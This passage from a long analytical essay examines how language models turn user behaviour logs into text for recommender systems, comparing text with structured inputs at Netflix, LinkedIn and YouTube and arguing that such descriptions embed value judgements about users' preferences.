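| Last ten and an untrained profile | 0.187 | 0.312 |
| Last ten and a learned profile | 0.221 | 0.330 |

Training the preference model shrank the relative benefit of the learned profile from 84% to 7%. At Netflix, training increased the relative benefit of the rewrite from 12.5% to 35%. Several differences between the experiments could explain the opposite results. Tan and colleagues add the profile to recent events, so a trained model can still learn from those events directly, whereas Shi and colleagues, at Netflix, replace the history with the rewrite. The Netflix preference model also has to process as many as 100 events in template form, so tidying the text should help it more.

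A learned description is clearly worth having when the preference model is fixed, as when a company rents one. When engineers can also train the preference model, the benefit varies, and they would have to measure it for their own system. The benefit may also shrink over time, because a stronger preference model should gain less from a description that cleans up a cluttered log or adds information about the catalogue. Shi and colleagues' main results come from a verbalizer with 8 billion parameters, from a family that newer models outperform.

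### When a thumbs up becomes a strong preference

The larger of Shi and colleagues' verbalizers, with 32 billion parameters, described one thumbs up for *Stranger Things* as a "strong preference signal" and an "enthusiastic rating". The researchers describe this as a move from rewriting to abstraction, and note that nobody had prompted the model to write such summaries. The record is only an illustration, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

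Netflix's own rating scale makes "enthusiastic" a slightly awkward word for the single thumb up in the record, because it would be a better description of two. The Next Web's *Netflix’s new ‘double thumbs up’ rating isn’t enough for nerds like us* (2022) reported that the company added a double thumbs up in April 2022, its first change to the ratings since it dropped stars in 2017. Netflix's *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations* explains to members that one thumb means they liked a title and two mean they loved it. The company uses one thumb to recommend similar titles and two to make more specific recommendations, perhaps of other shows with the same cast.

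A defender of tuning can answer that a preference model can learn from inaccurate descriptions, as long as the verbalizer writes "enthusiastic" for one thumb up and something else for two thumbs up. But if it writes "enthusiastic" for both, the text no longer distinguishes liking from loving.

The training described above does little to prevent that collision. In an invented example, members who have given a series one thumb choose a similar title next 30% of the time, and members who have given it two thumbs do so 60% of the time, with the remaining choices spread evenly over the nine other candidates. The similar title is the best guess for both groups. If the groups are the same size, a judge that makes this guess is right 45% of the time, whether or not it can tell one thumb from two. A reward for correct first choices is therefore no higher when the verbalizer preserves the difference.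 Log loss would be lower for a judge that can tell the groups apart, because a single estimate of 45% is too high for one group and too low for the other. Shi and colleagues tried a reward based on the full ranking, but it produced no gain over the template.

Training may even reward exaggeration. If the word "enthusiastic" makes the judge give the thumbs up more weight, and this leads to more correct picks, the verbalizer will learn to use the word regardless of how the member felt. The resulting text is instructions to the judge, written as a description of the member.

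That is harmless as long as the judge, or a model trained on the same texts, is the only reader. But supporters of learned profiles also value them because other readers can use them. Wu and colleagues say people could inspect and edit the summaries, and any language model could use them without retraining. A support agent or simulated user that receives "enthusiastic rating" has not had the second stage of training, so it will take the phrase in its ordinary sense.

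### Putting values into the objective

The most common objection to tuning for prediction is that the result depends on what the engineers choose to predict. People often watch things they later regret, and a text tuned to predict plays may be poor at revealing regret. Supporters can accept this and reply that if predicting plays is the wrong goal, the engineers should choose a better one and tune the text for that.

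Some evidence suggests that a profile tuned for one kind of prediction can be much less useful for another. Tan and colleagues trained a language model to write profiles that predict a person's next item, then gave the profiles to a second model. On Amazon Books, the second model picked the next item correctly 58.2% of the time from the profile alone, against 59.2% from the full history. When it predicted how many stars the person would give a book, its average error was 1.54 stars with the profile and 0.86 with the history. Training does not fully explain this gap, since profiles from an untrained model did slightly worse, with an error of 1.64 stars. But rewarding the first model for predicting items put little pressure on it to write profiles that predict ratings better.

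Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, used ratings as the goal instead. Their system writes one profile of the person and another of the item, and a fixed model predicts the rating from the pair. The reward is

R = 1 − |y − ŷ| / 4,

where y is the real rating and ŷ the predicted one on a scale of one to five stars. A prediction that misses by one star earns 0.75, and one that misses by four earns nothing. On Amazon Books the average error was 0.46 stars, against 0.93 for the same model reading the last ten interactions, and without the reinforcement learning the share of exactly correct predictions fell from 64.4% to 51.8%. One of the profiles notes that a music reviewer is generous with high ratings and names two albums that got less than five stars. The system also receives average ratings and other people's reviews of the item, so its error can't be compared directly with Tan and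 colleagues'. Still, details about rating habits appear in the text when predicting ratings is what earns the reward.

Wu and colleagues found that a summariser trained only on next activities outperformed the untrained one in 16 of 19 tests on new tasks or datasets. The exceptions included guessing a person's age, where accuracy fell from 27.4% to 24.6%, and predicting ratings of local businesses, where it fell from 11.8% to 11.1%. Most targets overlap with the next activity, so a summary tuned to predict that activity will usually contain some information about them, but the amount is hard to know without testing.

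GenRec's answer to the objection is to change what counts as a good ranking. Li and colleagues worry that a ranker trained on raw behaviour would favour binge-watching over discovery, and series over games. They therefore use separate reward models, which estimate how much each recorded engagement is worth. Some estimate whether it is the kind of engagement after which members return to the service or explore more of the catalogue. Others balance the mix of films, series, games and podcasts, or of new and old titles, to suit Netflix's business goals. Each training example gets a weight w from these estimates, and the ranking loss becomes

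L = − Σ w × log p(y | x),

where x is the text and y the title the member engaged with. An engagement with a weight of 2 counts as if it had happened twice. Li and colleagues chose this over full reinforcement learning, which had given further gains in early experiments, because it is simpler, more stable and cheaper.

These weights can correct a good deal. If many people click on sensational titles but soon give up on them, low weights for those clicks will push the titles down the list. The reward models can also use parts of the log that the verbalizer leaves out, so the weights bring some of that information back into training.

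But it comes back only as an average over everybody who has the same text. The best prediction under the weighted loss is

p(y | x) = E[w × 1{Y = y} | x] / E[w | x],

which is the weighted share of people with text x who chose y. Changing the weights changes this share, but there is still only one share for each text.

Take the 100 people whose logs all became one line about four episodes of *Night Ferry*. As before, 60 chose the episodes and 40 let autoplay run. Suppose that in each group 80% watch another thriller next and 20% watch a documentary:

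| How the episodes started | Thriller next | Documentary next |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen deliberately | 48 | 12 |
| Carried by autoplay | 32 | 8 |

Without weights, the model gives the thriller a probability of 80%. Suppose a reward model that takes the whole log as input assigns a weight of 0.25 to thrillers watched by the autoplay group, because they seldom lead to lasting satisfaction, and a weight of 1 to everything else. The 32 thrillers then count as 8, so the weighted totals are 56 thrillers and 20 documentaries, and the thriller's probability falls to 74%. The model gives this same probability to both groups, although it should be 50% for Ana's group and 80% for Ben's.

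Stronger weights don't help. If the engineers ignore the autoplay group's thrillers, the shared probability is still 71%. If they raise the weight of every documentary above 2.8, documentaries come first for Ana, but also for Ben, who would still prefer a thriller under the same weights. No set of weights can give the two different rankings, because the weights only affect training and the ranker receives the same text for both. If the verbalizer had printed the episodes with their times, the same weights could have trained the ranker to treat the two patterns differently.

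Someone who favours tuning would therefore want to use the satisfaction estimates to train the verbalizer as well as the ranker. In GenRec, engineers wrote the selection rules and tested the shorter prompts by measuring offline ranking quality. A verbalizer rewarded for predicting satisfaction might learn to mention autoplay without an engineer writing a rule for it.

With Shi and colleagues' algorithm, though, multiplying the reward by GenRec's weights would have almost no effect. All the texts in a group describe the same history and are scored on the same prediction, so they would have the same weight, w. Multiplying every reward by w also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by w, so it cancels out of the advantage. Only the balance with the length reward would change. Engineers could instead apply the weight to the advantage, so that valuable engagements lead to larger updates.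 Or they could change the prediction target from the next title to the outcome they care about, such as whether Ana would endorse more of the same the next day, but they would need a record of her answer.

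## The view that some behaviour should not be put into text

A verbalizer has to express behaviour in words, whatever outcome engineers tune it for. Suppose a LinkedIn member has liked 31 of the last 40 posts by a former colleague. A verbalizer can write that down, but the model must then interpret the digits, relate the two numbers, and weigh the result against similar sentences about other authors. A model that takes *structured input* receives behaviour as numbers, identifiers or learned vectors, so engineers could give it the ratio, 0.775. On this view, engineers should give the model counts, relationships and long histories in that form, and keep text for things people wrote, such as posts and job descriptions.

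### LinkedIn's abandoned text ranker

The best evidence for this comes from LinkedIn's feed, where Hertel and colleagues tried text first. Their prompt, much like 360Brew's, described the member's history and a candidate post, then ended with a question such as "Will the member click on this post?" They used a fine-tuned language model's probability of answering "Yes" as the score, and asked similar questions about likes and comments.

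This ranker never beat the production model online. One problem was that the language model did not always make good use of numbers in the prompt, such as "# of Likes: 382". The ranker also struggled with posts from inside a member's network, though not with those from outside it, where it performed well. The team found it hard to express the strength of a connection in a prompt. This was a serious weakness, since *Connected Content Retriever* (Tang, 2026), a paper on an earlier stage of the same system, reports that content from a member's network makes up over 70% of what people see and respond to in the feed.

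The like counts were in the text, so the problem was that the model could not easily use them, not a collision. The team started from models such as Llama 3, released in 2024, and a newer model might make better use of the same line.

Length was the other obstacle, because each post took hundreds of tokens. At 300 tokens per post, for example, a history of 1,000 posts would take 300,000.

### Two vectors per post

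The replacement, Feed SR, represents each post in the history by one vector and the member's response by another. It covers up to 1,000 impressions from the past year. For each post, the system converts features such as its content, identifiers and numerical signals into lists of numbers, and joins them into a vector X. The response starts as a row of zeros and ones, a, with one place for each action the system recognises, such as a like, a comment or a long pause on the post. A learned matrix W and offset b turn this row into a vector:

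A = aW + b.

The model then processes the sequence X₁, A₁, X₂, A₂, and so on, up to 2,000 vectors, which is 150 times shorter than the hypothetical text version. Both rankers are transformers, which compare each position with the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons falls by a factor of about 150², or 22,500.

In live tests against the previous production ranker, Feed SR increased time spent by 2.10% and the number of likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. It used about 80% fewer features, because the raw history made most of the hand-made ones unnecessary.

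Two kinds of signal were still worth supplying separately. Adding the popularity of the candidate post improved AUC for predicting long pauses by 2.5%. A member's own history cannot show how many other people liked a post that appeared an hour ago. Removing measures of affinity between members lowered the same AUC by 0.3%. The history contains evidence of whose posts a member likes, but counts over longer periods still helped. Feed SR adds many of these popularity and affinity signals after the transformer has processed the history.

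The live test compared Feed SR with the old ranker, not with the text ranker, so it does not isolate the effect of replacing text with vectors. Netflix's GenRec is also a clear counterexample to any general claim that text rankers fail online. The results may differ because the two services recommend different things. Pretraining gives a language model some information about many films, but not about a LinkedIn post written a few hours ago. A post's author can also matter more to a reader than its subject, whereas a viewer's opinion of a film rarely depends on a professional connection to its director.

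Feed SR's gains also varied with members' activity. Time spent rose by 2.38% among daily users and 0.82% among monthly users, with no significant change for new members. 360Brew, which reads text, had its largest offline lead among members with little history. Hertel and colleagues help such members by using a small language model to turn their profiles into vectors, which improved AUC by more than 2% for people with fewer than ten past actions. *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that LinkedIn also uses vectors from language models to find posts by people a member does not follow. LinkedIn has therefore reserved language models for reading text, while its feed ranker takes members' actions as structured input.

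### Patterns across many people

Identifiers can carry information that a description of one person lacks. Suppose people who watch videos about repairing accordions also tend to watch videos about rye bread. Nobody could infer this from the titles, or from the log of someone who has only watched the accordion videos. A recommender can learn it by giving each video its own vector and fitting those vectors to everybody's behaviour.

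A language model trained on many people's histories written as text can also learn such patterns, but it has to link them to titles, which share words with other titles. A plain identifier is unambiguous, but it is useless for a new video because nobody has watched it yet.

*Semantic IDs* are a compromise that represents each item as a short sequence of learned codes, some of which related items can share. To make one, a system turns an item's content into a vector, say (5.2, 1.9), and finds the nearest entry in a list of vectors called a codebook. If that is entry 14, with the value (5, 1), the remainder is (0.2, 0.9). The nearest entry in a second codebook might be number 7, with the value (0, 1). The semantic ID is then (14, 7), and a model can apply what it has learned about code 14 to a new video that shares it. Real systems use longer vectors and usually more codes.

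YouTube uses semantic IDs in production. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) trains these codes so that videos people often watch together have similar codes. In a simplified test, removing this signal reduced the share of cases in which the right video was among the top ten from 14.4% to 12.6%. The prompts in that test contained no watch history, so the codes may add less when a model has access to that history.

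The benefit varies by dataset. *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven systems based on semantic IDs under common conditions. Using patterns across people helped several systems on short videos and Yelp businesses, but on video games, most systems that used these patterns did worse than a basic one that didn't. No design was best on every dataset, and SASRec, which uses plain item numbers, beat several of the newer systems on two of the three.

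A prompt can also combine text with other representations. PLUM's prompts mix semantic IDs with ordinary text, such as channel names, and special tokens for numbers, such as the fraction of a video somebody watched.

### Writing the comparison down

A verbalizer could try to describe how a person compares with others. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring What Makes You Unique*, for a system that writes product reviews as a particular person would. The system takes eight of the person's past reviews and finds other people's reviews of the same items. For each item, it sorts the reviewers into five clusters and picks the most typical reviewer from each of the four clusters that don't include the person. A language model compares their reviews with the person's for writing style, emotional tone and content, then summarises the differences in a profile. The profile might describe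 her as harsher about weak villains than most reviewers, which nobody could tell from her reviews alone.

The gains were small. On reviews of CDs, the system scored 0.204 on METEOR, which measures overlap in wording with the person's real review, compared with 0.196 for an ordinary summary. On books, picking the other reviewers at random lowered the score only from 0.241 to 0.238, which is within the variation between runs. The profile can also describe only the kinds of difference the prompt asks for.

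Later that year, Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, called comparison in language "structurally ill-suited" to the task and used subtraction instead. If e is the vector for a person's review and e₁ to e_m are the vectors for other people's reviews of the same item, the difference is

d = (1/m) Σ (e − eⱼ).

A model with 7 billion parameters that received these vectors scored 0.316 on books, while one with 32 billion that used the written comparison scored 0.300. Some of that advantage may come from training, because the researchers trained the components that supply the vectors but used only prompts for the written method. The vectors were a poor substitute for text, since the score fell to 0.223 without the person's past reviews in the prompt. With those reviews and a vector for the person, but no difference vector, the score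 was 0.311, so the comparison with other people added only 0.005.

### What text does better

Text has practical advantages that these scores do not measure. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, describe the system that writes LinkedIn's summaries of job-seekers. Like Wu and colleagues, they value text because people can edit it and other models can use it without retraining. They also asked 20 colleagues to rate the factual accuracy of summaries of themselves, which nobody could do with a vector, and the summaries scored 4.05 out of 5.

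Vectors are harder to transfer. If engineers change the model that produces them, the same numbers no longer mean the same things, and every ranker that uses them may need retraining. Semantic IDs have a similar problem. *SIDScope* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which engineers gave codes to items that had lacked them, but the existing recommender found none of the new items until the engineers adapted it too.

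Arora and colleagues found in an offline test at LinkedIn that a learned text summary improved a job predictor's AUC by 3.50%, while adding a vector for the member improved it by only 0.26%. The test favoured text, though, because the predictor was a language model and they added the vector only at its final layer.

Text can also help with new items, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders*. They compared a system that identifies items by title with TIGER, which uses semantic IDs. The table gives the share of cases in which the right item was among the top ten:

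| Items | Known, titles | Known, semantic IDs | New, titles | New, semantic IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | 4.2% | 6.5% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Short videos | 4.7% | 7.2% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Games | 4.8% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.4% |

There were only 48 new toys, but the other two datasets had more than 600 new items each and show the same pattern.

Much of TIGER's trouble with new items comes from having to generate their codes. It can start with any of 256 codes, but on average only about 35 can follow the first, and about 1.3 can follow the second. If it chooses a familiar code that the new item doesn't share, it can no longer generate that item's ID. A ranker that takes semantic IDs as input, without generating them, avoids this problem. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial, says that Google, Kuaishou and Meta use semantic IDs this way, and that doing so improves their results for new items.

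### Choices inside the vectors

Structured input avoids misleading adjectives, but engineers still have to decide what to include. Feed SR's data include every impression with a click, but only a random tenth of those without one. A whole run of ignored posts can therefore disappear from the data, as in the earlier example of the recruiter's twelve posts. The rule, as Hertel and colleagues state it, also applies to a post that somebody read to the end without clicking.

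The row of zeros and ones covers only the actions that the engineers chose to list. It records a long pause if the time spent on a post passes a threshold that depends on the type of post. If the threshold is 15 seconds, pauses of 16 seconds and five minutes get the same mark. A verbalizer that wrote "read the post" for both would lose the same distinction.

Designers also choose how to order events. During training, Feed SR shuffles the posts within each session because the model would otherwise learn to rely on a member's responses to earlier posts in the session, which are not yet available when it ranks a new batch. This is sensible, but it prevents the model from learning any patterns in the order of posts within a session.

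Semantic IDs can also collide. In one catalogue of 12,101 beauty products, Ding and colleagues found that 20.5% of products shared their full code with another product under one method, and fewer than 0.1% did under another. If a history contains only these codes, a model cannot distinguish between purchases of products that share a code.

The difficulty of using digits and the length of written histories are therefore problems with text, and better models and cheaper computation should reduce them. Dropping events and merging different actions are problems for any encoding, because the data processing inequality applies to vectors as well as sentences. Suppose a video service used Feed SR's design, with positions in the action vector for "play", "thumb up" and "thumb down". Ana, who let autoplay run, and Ben, who chose each episode, would get the same action vector for every episode of *Night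 Ferry*. To record the difference, the engineers would have to add a position for autoplay, just as a template writer would have to add the word.

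## The view that describing behaviour is a value choice

Whoever decides whether autoplay gets a word in the text, or a position in a vector, needs a reason. For most of the engineers so far the reason has been a score: they keep a detail if it improves predictions enough to justify its cost. A fourth view holds that no score can settle some of these decisions, because they depend partly on what matters to people and how much. The argument has four premises:

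1. The same behaviour fits different preferences.
2. A description favours some of these readings over others, through what it keeps and what it calls things.
3. The errors fall on different people and cost them different amounts.
4. Accuracy in predicting recorded behaviour does not decide between the readings.

If all four hold, choosing a description requires judging what matters as well as comparing scores. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument about verbalizers, but its parts come from research on inferring preferences, the philosophy of science and the theory of measurement. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes inferring users' motivations from their interactions, is the closest in subject. The argument doesn't depend on anyone having bad motives. An engineer who drops short plays to save space has made a sensible technical decision, but may also have decided, without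 noticing, what matters about people's behaviour.

### Preferences that fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove an extreme version of the first premise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into two parts. A reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. If π is the complete rule for what the person does in every situation, then a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour when

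p(R) = π.

For any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One example is the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any preference.

Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Take the most sensible account of a person, with planner p and reward R, and define a reversed planner by −p(R) = p(−R). The pair (−p, −R) describes someone who wants the opposite of everything and is systematically bad at getting it. The two minus signs cancel, so this person behaves in exactly the same way, and the description is only slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, so their result depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely. They conclude that inferring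 preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation can't supply.

We share enough assumptions about each other to dismiss most of the readings of behaviour that the theorem allows. Few people, for example, would describe a viewer who picks four thrillers in a row as someone who hates thrillers and keeps failing to avoid them. The premise matters in practice only if several plausible readings remain, and psychology offers many.

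In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) imagine a smart pantry that orders food based on what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and had limited himself by buying only small bags. The pantry correctly predicts that he will eat more if there is more, so it orders larger bags. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an *inversion problem*, in which the goal involves a mental state that nobody has measured, so a system has to infer it from behaviour. More data of the same kind would only improve the prediction of how many Doritos he eats.

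Kleinberg and colleagues take their real example from an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. For white users in the United States, the feed ranked posts by Black friends lower than posts by white friends, and vice versa, even after the researchers controlled for interest in the content. Users said they valued posts from both groups about equally. The tool that suggests new friends didn't show the same pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the difference to automatic behaviour, since people scroll quickly but think before adding a friend. In a laboratory experiment that supports this explanation, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

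A quick click can therefore mean "I want more of this" or "I reacted without thinking". Other behaviour sometimes shows which. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing clicks with slower actions, such as finishing an article or commenting on it. This works only if somebody records the relevant facts. For example, radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, but developers of systems that imitate their diagnoses typically don't record how many hours each radiologist had worked.

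### What was on offer

The second premise is easiest to see in a formula from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), whose *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats everything a person does as a choice from a set of options, C. The probability of choosing option c* is

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c))),

where the sum runs over every option c in C. Here r is the person's reward function, and ψ translates each option into what would happen if the person took it. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better options: at zero the choice is random, and at very high values the person almost always picks the best. A system that observes the choice can then update its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

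P(r | c*) ∝ P(c* | r, C) × P(r).

The denominator includes the options the person turned down, so the same action can be evidence for different preferences depending on the alternatives. Switching off a robot reveals something about what a person wants because she could have left it running. Often nobody has a list of the options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that guessing the options wrong can lead to wrong conclusions about the person.

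Recommenders do have a partial list, in their records of what they displayed. Suppose a viewer's brother has borrowed her account for a week and filled her home screen with violent films. The service rates violence from 1 to 5, and the three films on the screen are rated 3, 4 and 5. She picks the one rated 3. The verbalizer prints that film and its rating, but leaves out the other two films.

Consider two possible preferences, equally likely at first. Either each extra point of violence lowers a film's value to her by 1, or it raises it by 1. With β = 1, the formula gives these results:

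| Options the model assumes | Chance of picking the 3 if she dislikes violence | Chance if she likes it | Conclusion: she dislikes violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 (the actual screen) | 67% | 9% | 88% |
| 1, 2, 3 (an ordinary screen) | 9% | 67% | 12% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9% | 9% | 50% |

She chose the mildest film available, but a model that assumes she saw an ordinary screen will infer that she probably likes violence. A ranker trained on outcomes doesn't calculate this formula, but it learns what people with that line in their history usually watch next. If most of them chose from ordinary screens, its predictions for her will be wrong in the same direction.

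Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because he hasn't noticed the cheaper pack beside it, which contains more. A robot that assumes he saw both will infer that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The researchers then ran simulations on small maps containing lava. A person demonstrated the best route available, and a robot inferred the person's preferences while assuming that a different set of routes were available.

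The errors were worst when the robot counted an excellent but unavailable route among the person's options and left out some routes the person did have. The average loss of reward was 2.06, compared with 0.23 and roughly zero in two similar arrangements, though a few very large losses pushed up the average. In one case the person chose the less bad of two terrible routes, and the robot concluded that the person wanted to take long routes through lava. The film example has the same structure, because the viewer had no mild film to choose and the model isn't given the 4 and the 5.

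Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger set of options when in doubt. In the last row of the table, the model then infers nothing about the viewer's taste for violence, which is better than inferring it incorrectly.

A verbalizer's label for an event can also contain an assumption about which options the user considered. *Not All Is Lost* (2026), a paper on repairing models of users' preferences, converts news logs by marking clicked stories "pos" and unclicked stories "neg". This treats every unclicked story as one that the reader considered and rejected, but many readers never reach the stories lower on the page. Kleinberg and colleagues mention eye-tracking research which found that people tend to click search results near the top even when better ones are further down. Marking all unclicked stories as negative therefore records some rejections that never happened, but omitting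 those stories would lose the real rejections. The label "displayed, not clicked" avoids both problems, but it takes up space and the model still has to interpret it.

Some prompts also require the model to infer motives. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) has a language model turn each day's log into "intent-level memories", each with a short phrase for what the person was trying to explore. The prompt in the *OneReason Technical Report* allows a link between two events only if the second shows learning, a narrowing of requirements, or a change of mind after a bad experience. Someone who has happily bought the same tea every month for three years also has a preference, but under this rule the model can't link those purchases.

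### Who bears the errors

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid judging how serious a mistake would be. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. In his example, we would demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

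Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that the same risk arises earlier, when scientists describe their data. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats exposed to dioxins, which became central to American regulation. Pathologists examined the same rat liver slides for the original study, for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts in 1990 used new, supposedly clearer categories but still disagreed, and settled the matter by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after this third count. An error in classifying a borderline growth could expose the public to more dioxin if the growth is called harmless, or impose needless costs on industry if it is called cancerous.

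Douglas adds that choosing categories and deciding which data to discard as unreliable can carry the same risk. A verbalizer's designers make both kinds of choice when they name events and write a selection rule.

Suppose 100 people regularly watch videos about sports betting late at night. Ninety of them enjoy the videos, ten are trying to stop gambling, and both groups click equally often. A text profile could include the statement "enjoys betting content", which would bring them more of it. Leaving it out costs each of the ninety a small benefit, b. Including it does each of the ten some harm, h. If we simply add up the effects, the statement should go in when

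90b > 10h,

that is, when the harm to one person is less than nine times the benefit to another. Their clicks don't reveal the ratio. They also can't tell us whether adding up is the right method, and plenty of people would say that no amount of late-night entertainment makes up for a relapse.

In practice, written profiles seem to be more accurate for some listeners and genres than for others. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) asked 64 employees of the music service Deezer to rate profiles of musical taste. One of three language models had written each profile from 15 tracks in a person's listening history. Each participant rated twelve of their own profiles and five of other people's, without knowing which were which. People generally rated their own profiles higher. The gap was larger for older listeners and those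 with narrow tastes, and smaller when more of the 15 tracks were rap. For all three models, the effect of rap remained after the researchers controlled for age, breadth of taste and the genres each person usually listened to.

The participants all worked for one company, and a clumsy description of someone's musical taste does little harm. Still, no one at Deezer intended to describe rap fans badly. The result for broad tastes probably arose simply because 15 tracks represent narrow tastes better than broad ones.

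A more worrying example comes from *EchoTrace* (2026), which compared user profiles that language models had generated from film ratings with what the users had reported about themselves. It classed about 25% of the generated genders and 93% of the occupations as fabricated. In some cases the models also exaggerated the majority, for example by making the larger gender group even larger. Guesses that lean towards the majority are wrong more often for members of the minority. People other than the user can also be harmed, like the Facebook friends whose posts sank down the feed.

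### Accurate about what?

Armstrong and Mindermann's proof contains an argument for the fourth premise. They assume an observer who can predict everything a person will do, and show that any reward function still fits that behaviour. Even perfectly accurate predictions would therefore not determine what the person prefers.

With real models, accuracy can settle some questions. For example, the two readings of the film viewer predict different choices when a mild film appears on her screen, so a model that had learned to tell them apart would make better predictions, and the engineers would notice. Accuracy can't help choose between readings that predict the same recorded behaviour, as with the two groups who watch betting videos, or Ana and Ben's equally likely next plays.

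Social scientists have long dealt with a similar difficulty. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a *construct*, which nobody can observe directly, from its *operationalisation*, the measurable thing used in its place. Some American health systems wanted to offer extra care to the patients who needed it most, and chose them using models that predicted the cost of each patient's care. But Black patients had less access to care, so their past care had cost less than that of white patients with the same needs. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients selected using one such model were Black. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health, and predicting costs more accurately would not have corrected this.

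"Enjoys thrillers" is a measurement of the same sort, using plays as a proxy for enjoyment. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives predicting clicks to infer attention as a case where people can easily forget that they are measuring something.

Jacobs and Wallach describe several ways to test a measurement, and some of them would suit a verbalizer:

- *Test-retest reliability* means getting the same result twice if nothing has changed. *EchoTrace* found that profiles could differ between runs on identical input.
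- *Discriminant validity* means not picking up some other construct by accident. If people's profiles change when a service turns on autoplay by default, the profiles are partly measuring the setting.
- *Predictive validity*, despite its name, differs from predicting held-out data. It requires the measurement to predict something related that played no part in constructing it. Engineers could check a profile made from plays against people's answers, a day later, about whether they were glad they watched.

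Checks like these will often settle the question, which limits what the argument can establish. If 80% of people in a survey regretted the episodes that autoplay had started, that would be reason enough to stop writing "enjoys", without any appeal to moral philosophy. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a small survey can help, because a model can apply what it learns to similar people who never answered. But somebody still has to decide what the survey should ask and when, because people may give different answers on the same night, the next morning and at the end of the year. Jacobs and Wallach separate disagreements about how to measure something from disagreements about what the thing is, and they regard the second kind as debates about values.

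### Could the values go in the objective?

An engineer might accept all this and still want the verbalizer to produce a neutral record, with the value judgements in the training objective, where colleagues can see and adjust them.

In reply to arguments like Rudner's, some philosophers of science proposed the same division of labour, in which scientists only report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which also takes a value judgement. But a scientist can state a probability without treating it as settled. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed. She still defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by considering the form in which they have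 to communicate their results.

Douglas's better reply is that decision-makers can't weigh risks that scientists took at an earlier stage and never mentioned. Similarly, neither the training objective nor GenRec's reward weights can distinguish between people whose histories have become the same text. Kleinberg and colleagues make the related point that having a system balance several goals at once doesn't help if the data contain no measure of the goal that matters.

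The engineer's proposal would work if the text were sufficient for every outcome that anyone might later add to the objective. The company could then change what it valued without changing the verbalizer. This is a strong reason to keep distinctions in the text even when they don't improve the current score. But when space runs out, somebody has to choose which outcomes the text will remain useful for before anyone sets the objective.

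### Will the next clicks correct it?

A bad description may do little lasting harm, because recommenders learn continuously. If a service wrongly infers that someone likes golf, she ignores the golf videos and they disappear within a week. This works well for many mistakes, as long as the text records that she ignored the videos.

It doesn't work for the film viewer. The model now gives an 88% probability that she likes violence, so it fills her next screen with the same kinds of films. She again picks the mildest, and the verbalizer again omits the alternatives. The same calculation now raises the probability to 98%. She has rejected the most violent films twice, and the probability that she likes violence has risen each time. The owner of the smart pantry has a different problem, because he eats the Doritos and so confirms the prediction.

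People also often adjust their behaviour to their best guess about how a system works, as *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) notes. A man who has just been diagnosed with an illness might avoid articles about it because he doesn't want to see them in his feed for months. This gives him some control over his feed, but his log now shows no interest in a subject he very much wanted to read about. A verbalizer that treats clicks as a direct measure of interest will describe him wrongly.

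Any correction also comes only after the system has made an error. The delay hardly matters when the error is recommending a dull film, but it might matter a lot to someone who has started gambling again, or to a job-seeker whose ideal vacancy closed while the system was still learning. An editable profile would at least let people object in words.

### Which choices matter

The remaining objection is that the argument applies too broadly. Every verbalizer has a date format and a field order. If describing behaviour is a value choice, so are those, and the term no longer identifies anything worth worrying about.

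One threshold is to treat a choice in a verbalizer as morally significant only when defensible alternatives lead to different treatment of people. "Defensible" excludes absurd readings, such as that a viewer who keeps choosing thrillers hates them. "Treatment" means what people can see, get or do as a result, so a change in the third decimal place of a ranking score counts only if it alters what someone is offered.

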